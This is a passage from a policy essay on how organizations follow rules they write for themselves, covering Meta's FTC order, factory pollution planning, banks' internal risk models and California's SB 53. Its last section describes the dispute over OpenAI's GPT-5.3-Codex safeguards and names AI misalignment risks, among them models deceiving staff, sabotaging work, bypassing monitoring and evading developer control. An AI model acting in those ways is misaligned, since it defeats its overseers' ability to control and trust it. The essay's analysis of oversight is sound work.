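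In 2023, the FTC used the findings to propose tightening the order. Meta (2024) filed a 179-page response. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* concluded that the commission had the power to change the order, but Meta was also challenging the process in federal court. A lower court dismissed that challenge, and an appeals court revived it. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government asked the court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to halt the proceedings, arguing that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the agency to modify its own orders.

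The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told the judge that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Meta is entitled to argue this, since a company that negotiates a settlement has an interest in knowing who can change it. But if the rules stay the same for years after an assessor finds them inadequate, the company has less reason to fear a critical report.

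An organization that cannot amend an order on its own authority may still be able to negotiate with the regulator to cancel it, unless a court objects. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to approve a settlement between the FTC and TikTok that would have canceled an earlier consent decree, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

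The largest recent penalty for misleading privacy statements came from a state court. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The statements concerned privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the investigation of app developers that Facebook promised after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

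The jury counted 43 million violations of New Mexico's unfair practices law, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state initially won $220 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew reduced to $25 billion in October. The reduced amount is about $580 per violation and five times what Facebook paid the FTC for its conduct toward users nationwide.

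Meta plans to appeal. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) thought the company had a strong basis for arguing that the penalty should be lower.

Mahoney's objection resembles the Minnesota court's worry in the streetcar case, and very large penalties for inaccurate statements could lead companies to promise less. But the judge found that when Facebook promised a thorough investigation of developers, it knew it could not carry one out, partly because of its own poor records. Discouraging such promises does little harm. A company that sincerely promises strong protection and falls short is a harder case, because a penalty multiplied by the number of users could be just as large unless the judge takes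 the company's good faith into account.

### Do privacy officers have any power?

Large companies now employ chief privacy officers, and scholars disagree about how much these officers change. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). The officers said the FTC's broad power over "unfair" and "deceptive" practices helped them in their work. Because nobody could be sure what the agency would object to next, companies could not just complete a checklist and needed someone senior who could anticipate what customers and regulators would consider a violation of trust. State laws that forced companies to disclose data breaches also helped, by making failures public and expensive.

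If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, a company's vague policy protects it, but a vague law enforced by an active regulator leaves it exposed and gives its privacy officer an argument for being careful.

Waldman is much less optimistic. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he applied Edelman's theory of how companies shape the law to privacy programs. He argued that policies, impact assessments, training and audits had become symbols of compliance, and that regulators and courts were starting to accept them as actual compliance. For his earlier *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and others who built technology products, and found that the ambitious view of privacy that Bamberger and Mulligan's officers described had mostly not reached the people designing the products.

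Some of the disagreement comes from who was interviewed. A leading privacy officer has reasons to describe the job as influential, and may believe it is. An engineer may not know that a lawyer stopped a risky project before it reached the engineering team. Both accounts could accurately describe the same company, if its privacy officer has the chief executive's attention but little control over what the engineers build.

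Facebook's history up to 2019 fits Waldman's account better. The company had a mandated privacy program and favorable reports while, according to the FTC, it based enforcement of its rules for developers on its own financial interests. But neither Facebook nor the officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied are typical, since regulators singled out Facebook for misconduct and Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose officers with strong reputations.

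Records of product decisions would be more informative than further interviews. Researchers could sample proposals that went through privacy review and count how often the review changed or stopped one that would have made money. Meta's 2020 order already requires the company to document such decisions and compile quarterly reports, which the FTC can request. If the reviews almost never cost the company money, that would support Waldman.

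A low count could also mean that engineers had learned what the privacy office would reject and stopped proposing it. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure the data the products send out, as Andow and colleagues did for mobile apps. They could follow companies for several years before and after each one gave its privacy officer the power to block a launch, and compare them with similar companies that didn't make this change. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, products from the companies that made the change would begin to collect and share less data than products from the others. Waldman's account instead implies that those companies would produce more paperwork while the data flows would look about the same.

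## Pollution-prevention plans and self-reporting by factories

Factories provide better evidence than privacy offices on whether writing a plan changes what an organization does. Since the late 1980s, large American manufacturers have had to report how many pounds of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and the federal government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. During the 1990s, 14 states also required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals, so researchers could compare pollution from factories that had to plan with pollution from those that didn't.

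### What a Massachusetts plan contains

Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace Massachusetts's 1989 Toxics Use Reduction Act to a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, the environmental group MassPIRG seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously approved the resulting act.

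The act requires a factory to analyze how it uses toxic chemicals and how they flow through the plant, write a plan for using less of them, and report to the state on its planning. A state-authorized planner must certify that the plan meets the act's criteria.

A workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent, for example, would work out how much solvent it uses, how much evaporates and how much leaves as waste. It might then consider covering its tanks or switching to a water-based cleaner. The planner would certify the quality of the plan but not any drop in pollution. The workshop could then legally carry on as before, because the act sets no targets for individual firms and does not require them to follow their plans.

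The state cannot punish a factory for missing the goals in such a plan, so the factory has little legal reason to write it vaguely or loosen it later. The danger is that the factory will treat planning as paperwork. Congress was stricter with large chemical facilities in 1990, requiring them to carry out their accident-prevention plans as well as write them.

### Comparing 31,000 factories

Reported releases were falling across the country, so a decline in Massachusetts would not by itself show that the state's law worked. By the mid-2000s, the national total had dropped by more than 45% since the inventory began, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of a Harvard research project.

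One of the project's studies, Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), addressed this problem by following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Because only some states had adopted planning laws, she could test whether plants covered by these laws cut their releases more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals to the inventory than other plants. She adjusted for differences in residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and the characteristics of plants and their owners.

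Stavins and Miller report that plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases by 30% more than plants that were not. The plants required to plan were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of treating it afterward. Coglianese and Nash cite an earlier estimate, which Bennear presented at a conference, that regulated plants cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

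This is a large effect for laws that mostly required paperwork, and the comparison group makes it more convincing than the before-and-after figures for meat plants or car chases. But states that adopt planning laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. In Massachusetts, for instance, firms had just seen the state come close to banning chemicals. If they cut pollution to prevent another attempt at a ban, Bennear's estimate would include the effect of that threat as well as that of planning.

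### Chemicals that disappear from the data

Another problem is that factories report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a threshold amount. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold can stop reporting it while still releasing almost as much.

Stavins and Miller describe a companion study that measured this effect in Massachusetts, where factories must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. When a factory stopped reporting a chemical, the state asked for the reason on its form, but only about a third of factories answered. The researchers used those answers to predict why the others had stopped, relying largely on how close each factory had been to the threshold.

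They illustrated the problem with a hypothetical factory that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases have fallen from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its actual releases could still be 995.

The study found that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might be due to such gaps. That figure assumes factories kept releasing each missing chemical at its last reported level forever, so the true share is probably lower. When the researchers ranked factories by reported releases and divided them into four groups, ignoring behavior around the thresholds could also put a factory in the wrong group 45% of the time.

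Factories in any state could drop below a threshold, so this does not necessarily bias Bennear's comparison. It would exaggerate the effect of planning if factories in the planning states dropped below it more often. They may have had an extra motive, since using less of a chemical could exempt them from both planning for it and reporting it. The strategic behavior would then appear in the factory's measurements, even if its plan never changed.

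### Why planning might work, and why the gains might fade

Coglianese and Lazer's model offers one explanation for Bennear's result, which is that a factory forced to study its waste will make any change that pays for itself. Stavins and Miller add that this concentrates the reductions where they are cheapest. A factory that only has to cover a tank will probably do it, but one that would have to rebuild its production line will not carry out its plan. They also suggest that annual progress reports help because they make it possible to compare factories in the same industry. A plant that learns it uses twice as much solvent as a similar competitor has good reason to think it could use less.

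Many participants at the conference where Bennear presented her work doubted that planning could achieve much more than this. Coglianese and Nash report that the participants expected the largest improvements to require firms to make major investments or change their business strategies, which a plan alone would not persuade them to do. Smaller firms might also lack the staff or money to plan well.

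Coglianese has written elsewhere that the reductions from planning laws shrink over time. The simplest explanation is that a factory finds the cheap changes when it writes its first plan and finds fewer of them when it writes later ones. But some participants at the same conference expected the benefits to grow, because a company might not use what it had learned until it designed its next product or production process.

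*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011) provides some evidence on timing, using releases from 7,157 plants between 1988 and 2003 to study 38 state pollution-prevention programs. Bui classified the programs by whether they offered technical assistance, education, grants or awards, or imposed filing fees or penalties for failing to report, so the study does not directly test planning laws.

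Bui found that releases were about 12% lower after a state adopted a program. The reduction was about 23% in states that acted before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, but only about 5% in states that acted later, which is too small to distinguish from chance. She suggests that factories in the later states had already learned useful techniques from the earlier states. If planning spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison group would have benefited too, and her estimate would be too low.

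The 23% figure is less certain than it looks because Bui's data begin in 1988, so she had little or no information on earlier releases in the states that adopted programs first. She also estimated that the federal act cut releases by 65 to 76%, but the act applied to the whole country at once, so she had no comparison group.

In the early states, educational programs had a large effect that later weakened. Technical assistance became slightly more effective, at least for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not already regulate. Bui suggests that effects may fade because factories cut pollution when they fear stricter regulation, then relax when it doesn't come. Apart from changes to the Clean Air Act in 1990, the government had not tightened its regulation of toxic pollutants since the first state programs began in 1984. Bui's explanation also fits the history of the Massachusetts law.

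Bui's results on fees and penalties add to the doubts about self-reported data. Filing fees, which came with closer monitoring by the state, were associated with higher reported releases. She thinks factories may have changed their reporting rather than their pollution, since reporting too much is safer than reporting too little for a factory under scrutiny. Non-reporting penalties reduced releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. She writes that the figures for most other chemicals were almost impossible to check.

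Bennear herself was later cautious about flexible regulation in general, which includes planning laws and emissions trading. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, she and Coglianese describe its gains as "marginal and at times only potential" and question whether those gains justify using it more.

### Leniency for factories that report themselves

Factories had to comply with the planning laws, which makes those laws easier to evaluate than programs that firms choose to join. For example, more than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary program that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up with their industry in 1998. They polluted less than in 1992, but a study that Coglianese and Nash summarize found that many of the improvements came before the program.

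The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy raises the same difficulty. It gives factories an incentive to look for and report their own violations. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the policy reduces or eliminates civil penalties if a factory finds a violation through a documented internal audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days, a clear deadline that the factory cannot change.

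This offer's appeal depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a factory discovers a violation that would cost $20,000 to fix and carries a $100,000 fine. If it discloses the violation, it pays only for the repair. If it says nothing and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the problem, its expected cost is 0.30 × $120,000, or $36,000, so disclosure is cheaper. At a 10% chance, the expected cost of silence is only $12,000, which is less than the cost of the repair.

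A factory might disclose a minor violation to please the agency and never conduct another serious audit. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when factories that had promised to police themselves followed through. They examined compliance practices and results in a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

Factories were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Factories with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

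Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not. Short and Toffel explain that a factory can have its own reasons for wanting to comply, which enforcement can either support or undermine. Regular inspections remind managers that compliance matters and assure them that competitors cannot easily cheat. A manager who promises internal audits only to escape a threatened penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. A consultant at the conference on management-based strategies had similarly observed that companies get better results from environmental management systems they want than from systems that others press on them.

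The difference could also arise because regulators presumably threaten factories they already distrust, which might have broken their promises anyway. The finding on surveillance is harder to explain away, because inspectors tend to concentrate on troubled factories and frequent inspections uncover more violations, both of which would make closely watched factories look worse.

A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), reached a similar conclusion about poor compliers. It found that voluntary disclosure could be a reliable sign of future compliance at factories with clean records. It found no such evidence at factories with more problematic histories, so self-policing seems to work best at the factories regulators have the least reason to worry about.

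Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". The EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, a voluntary program launched in 2000, offered participants exemptions from routine inspections. Participants had to comply with environmental laws and have a record of going beyond them, which should have excluded many of the firms least likely to keep their promises. But if inspections help even well-meaning firms follow through, a lower fine for a self-reported violation is a safer reward than fewer inspections.

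## Banks that set capital requirements with their own risk models

In Massachusetts, a factory could escape the planning law by cutting its use of a chemical to just below a threshold. A large bank can lower its capital requirement without changing its business, because the requirement depends partly on the bank's own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default.

Capital is the money a bank has from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank has lent out €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss, but if borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the bank cannot pay back its depositors in full.

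The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, writes the standards on which most countries base their capital rules. Its *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks should use their income and reserves to cover ordinary losses, and need capital for rare, much larger ones. It adds that banks have an incentive to hold as little capital as possible, because this frees money for profitable investments. If banks hold too little, the public shares the cost. In the United States, the federal government provides a safety net when banks fail (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

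### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

The committee's first agreement, Basel I (1988), sorted assets into a few groups and gave each a fixed risk weight. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. A €1 million loan therefore required €80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling restaurant chain. This gave banks a reason to prefer the restaurant chain, which would pay more interest for the same capital.

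Under Basel II, which took effect in 2007, banks could keep a standard approach much like the old one, or they could estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year and put it into a formula written by the Basel Committee. Under the advanced version, they also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

Banks needed a supervisor's approval to set capital requirements with their own models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. It then had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. This approval requirement is similar to the one Braithwaite wanted for companies' self-written rules.

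### How a lower estimate reduces the requirement

Suppose a bank makes a €1 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years to run. It estimates a 1% chance that the company will default within a year, and expects to lose 45% of the money if that happens. The formula converts the 1% into the chance of default in a downturn so severe that it should happen only once in a thousand years. For this borrower, that chance is about 14%. The capital requirement is then:

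(14% × 45% − 1% × 45%) × 1.26 = 7.4% of the loan

The subtraction removes ordinary losses, which the bank should cover from income and reserves. The 1.26 adjusts for the length of the loan.

The table shows the same calculation for other estimates. The risk weights come from *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprint of an annex to Basel II, and the capital is 8% of the weighted amount.

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required on €1 million |
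|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €91,888 |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €73,856 |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €55,688 |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | €39,576 |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €23,720 |
| Standard approach, whatever the estimate | 100% | €80,000 |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it saves €18,168 in capital on the same loan to the same company. The savings are greatest for borrowers that already look safe. Cutting an estimate by a quarter of a percentage point saves €7,632 if the bank starts from 1%, but €16,112 if it starts from 0.5%.

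A bank writes a method that sets how much capital it must hold, whereas the organizations in the earlier cases wrote rules about their own conduct. The bank can follow its method exactly, meet the requirement, and still have too little capital.

A bank can bias its risk estimates even when they are as precise as a 0.5% chance of default. Nobody can prove a single estimate wrong, because a company with a 0.5% chance of default sometimes defaults and one with a 5% chance usually doesn't. A bias becomes visible only across a large number of loans.

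### What German banks predicted and what happened

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had the data to look for such a bias. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 large ones chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under its own models and others still under the standard approach. The banks estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans under the banks' own models.

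| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under the bank's own model | Under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults when their estimates affected their capital requirements, but slightly overestimated them when the estimates didn't. In the first case, borrowers defaulted almost one and a half times as often as the banks had predicted.

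The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. A bank that believes a loan is safer should be willing to charge less for it, particularly if competitors want the same customer. These banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, and those loans defaulted more often. Supervisors could not make this comparison because they did not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from changes in loan balances and companies' interest payments, which they could do for only about 4% of their observations.

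The banks' own models underestimated defaults in all five years, including the recovery, while the same banks' estimates for their other loans did not. The recession, one of several innocent explanations for the gap between predictions and defaults, does not easily explain this pattern, although the data begin in 2008 and models based on good years will underestimate defaults in a recession.

The two groups of loans might also have gone to different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. That bank's estimate of the company's probability of default, which counted toward its capital requirement, was 22 to 29% lower than the other bank's. At the median estimate, correcting the gap would raise the requirement from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

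Alternatively, supervisors may have approved unusual models first. The early models were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, so poor modeling does not easily explain why their estimates were too optimistic on average.

A "winner's curse" is harder to rule out. If several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model estimates the lowest risk may win, and only its estimate will appear in the data. The data could then understate risk even if no bank did so on purpose. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but point to the interest rates as evidence that the banks were aware of the risk. A bank that believed its own low estimate would probably have charged the customer less.

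The size of the underestimate also varied with how much banks had to gain from it. Among loans already under the new approach, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year. The underestimate was largest for the loans that looked safest, where a low estimate reduces required capital the most. Among the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. The largest of the 45 banks understated default probabilities less than the others, which fits this pattern less well.

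Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They conclude that banks "optimized" the rules, but do not accuse them of fraud. I think this is good evidence of strategic loosening, although it shows a pattern across banks and not what any particular manager intended.

Comparing dated versions of a policy would not have revealed the loosening. The bias was worse in loans banks made after the reform than in loans they made the year before. Banks did not noticeably lower their estimates for existing loans when they switched to the new approach, a change supervisors would probably have spotted. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that requires judgment, such as doubts about a company's management. A bank could do this without changing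 the approved model.

The reform led the 45 banks to increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach, especially to companies they rated as safe. Regulators had wanted to encourage lending to safer companies, but the banks understated the risk of these loans the most.

### Fifteen banks rate the same borrowers

*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses American data on syndicated loans, in which several banks share a large loan to one borrower. Fifteen American and foreign banks reported default probabilities for these loans between 2010 and 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the banks sharing the loan.

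One bank's estimates of borrowers' default probability were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report less risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of banks with low and high capital could differ by one percentage point, enough to change a typical portfolio's risk-weighted assets by about a third.

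Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that it reported lower risk estimates when its capital ratio was lower. A stable attitude to risk cannot explain this change within a bank, though it might explain why some banks hold less capital than others and also take a rosier view of their borrowers. Plosser and Santos argue that a lack of skill cannot explain the pattern either, because unskilled banks should make errors in both directions.

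Banks with little capital might also be choosier, joining only loans they consider unusually safe, but the relationship remained after Plosser and Santos accounted for how many of the available loans each bank joined. It was stronger among banks that had recently arranged a loan themselves. These banks have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower.

Among the eight banks that had arranged enough loans to compare, those with less capital charged more interest for a given reported default probability, which again suggests a motive for underreporting risk. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in their interest rates, so they seem to have priced loans using information that they left out of their reports.

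This study does not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so it cannot show which banks were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their official requirements. The German study does compare estimates with defaults, and it is reassuring that two such different methods both link low estimates to a shortage of capital. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), the published version of the American study, reports the same main pattern.

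### A floor at 72.5%

In December 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Under this legal limit, called the *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculations would give. The floor is an outside limit on a method the bank wrote itself, similar to the rules in some AI laws that set the minimum content of companies' safety frameworks.

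The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* gives an example, restated here in billions of euros. A bank's own models produce risk-weighted assets of €76 billion, while the standard calculations produce €140 billion. The floor is 72.5% of €140 billion, or €101.5 billion, and the bank must use this higher figure. Its minimum capital, 8% of risk-weighted assets, therefore rises from €6.08 billion to €8.12 billion.

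A bank has an incentive to lower its risk estimates until it reaches the floor, after which lower estimates no longer reduce its capital requirement. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it does not correct an understated estimate for any particular loan.

The main objection to the floor is that it ignores real differences in risk. A bank might lend only to companies whose true chance of default is 0.10%. Under its own model, it would need €23,720 of capital for each €1 million loan, but under the floor it would need €58,000 if the standard risk weight is 100%. The bank could switch to somewhat riskier companies and earn more interest without needing extra capital, which was the problem with Basel I.

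This concern is reasonable, but the German results weaken it. For the safest-looking quarter of loans, the banks' estimates implied a capital requirement of €1.90 for every €100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied €6.10. A floor of 72.5% would have been more accurate for these loans than the banks' models, requiring €5.80, again assuming a standard weight of 100%.

### The floor in late 2026

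European banks also complain that rivals elsewhere may not face the same floor. The EU is phasing in its floor. Walker (2025) reported in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full version would add €500 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average increase of 8%.

European regulators rejected the industry's calls for major changes to capital requirements in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations* (2026). The output floor was still in dispute that autumn. Supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resisted the French proposal, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making the EU's temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion.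 Banks cannot change the floor themselves, as they can their own estimates, but they can lobby to lower it.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority announced in January 2025 that it would delay its version of the rules, including the floor, until January 2027. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* calls adoption of the 2017 agreement across the EU, the UK and the US "fragmented".

American regulators issued new proposals in March 2026 to replace their earlier plan. They have rejected the output floor, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on December 1 that the Fed expected to finalize its rules shortly, but she gave no date.

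A country can reject the floor without being more lenient. The Basel Committee also allows countries to drop banks' own models and use only the standard calculations. Banks there could not reduce their requirements by lowering their estimates, so the country would not need a floor.

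## California's frontier AI law and the disputes over OpenAI's compliance

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires each of the largest AI developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine developers that break their own frameworks. Developers don't need the state's approval for these frameworks, whereas a bank needs a supervisor's approval before it can use its own models to set its capital requirement.

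A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the company over cyberattacks by its AI systems, though the suit's caption cites older and broader laws.

### Who has to comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which covers companies based on their computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

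Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

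- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

### Ten topics, few fixed answers

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
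- setting and testing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- using outside evaluators
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft or tampering
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure staff carry out the framework
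- managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

Like California's rules for car-chase policies, these requirements mostly list topics that developers must address. A developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it can set the threshold wherever it likes. The table shows what the law fixes and what it leaves to the company.

| Duty of a large developer | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
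|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Ten topics | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Follow the framework | Compliance is mandatory | What there is to comply with |
| Keep it up to date | Yearly review; material changes published, with a justification, within 30 days | Whether to weaken a rule, and for what reason |
| Publish a report with each new model | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | How to assess the risks |
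| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months by default | Another "reasonable schedule" |
| Report critical safety incidents | Four types of incident; 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the first judgment of whether an event qualifies |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | Covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Nothing |

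A company can cover a topic in its framework without committing itself to much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework under SB 53 since May 2026, states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could release a model without consulting any outside experts and still comply with that sentence. It would still have to disclose in its report on the model how far outside evaluators were involved.

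The 30-day rule on changes does little to stop a developer from loosening its framework when a requirement becomes inconvenient. Suppose a framework requires an outside test before every release, and the testers are running late. The developer could delete the requirement on June 1, release the model on June 2, and publish the new framework and its reasons on June 30. On a plain reading, that would comply with the rule, and no official has to find the reasons convincing. The rule is still useful because it creates a public record of dated versions with explanations, which researchers studying police or bank policies have rarely had.

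SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, does not have to prove intent when it accuses a company of deception. The SB 53 exception covers only statements, so a company that misreads its own framework in good faith and breaks it has still violated the law, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

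The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The law does not specify how to count violations, and the count could matter more than the maximum, as it did in New Mexico's privacy case against Meta.

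Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework. SB 53 therefore prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a suspected violation to the attorney general.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "High" in its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had never given a model that cybersecurity rating before. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate serious cyberattacks, but it chose the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

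A High rating has consequences under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework lists safeguards against people misusing a model and safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, said OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, but also called the wording "ambiguous". According to OpenAI, a model needs these safeguards only if it also has *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human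 direction.

The disagreement concerns two neighboring cells in a table, one describing the risks of a model with High cybersecurity capability and the other listing the safeguards.

| Text of the Preparedness Framework | The Midas Project's position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards: OpenAI must have protections of a High standard "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | A High cybersecurity rating triggers the requirement | The rating triggers it only together with long-range autonomy |
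| Risks: a model that can bypass monitoring is a danger "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release | The phrase shows when the safeguards are necessary |

The text supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards cell mentions one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and could easily have mentioned another. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode among the bill's sponsors, so the group has a stake in the law. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, says that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

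OpenAI's reading does have some support, though. It fits the purpose of the safeguards, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to sabotage its developer. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, and its planned response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has a High or Critical rating in any category. This suggests that whoever wrote the policy had in mind the combination of long-range autonomy and such a rating. The heading above the disputed cell also calls its contents "guidelines".

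Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It told Nolan it had relied on proxy tests and internal experts' judgment. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability, and its other results were mixed. The model succeeded in 80% of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

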